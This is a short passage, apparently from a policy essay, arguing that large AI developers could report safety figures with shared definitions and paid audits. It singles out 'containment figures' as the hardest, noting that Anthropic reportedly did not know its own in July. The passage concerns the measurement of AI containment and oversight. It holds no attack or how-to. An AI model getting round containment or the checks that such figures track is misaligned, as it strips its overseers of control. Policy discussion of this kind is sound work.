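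Large developers already collect some of these figures, so they would mainly need to agree on definitions, count what they don't yet count and pay for audits. The containment figures would probably take the most work, since even Anthropic didn't know its own in July. If it had been required to report them monthly, it would have had to find out.
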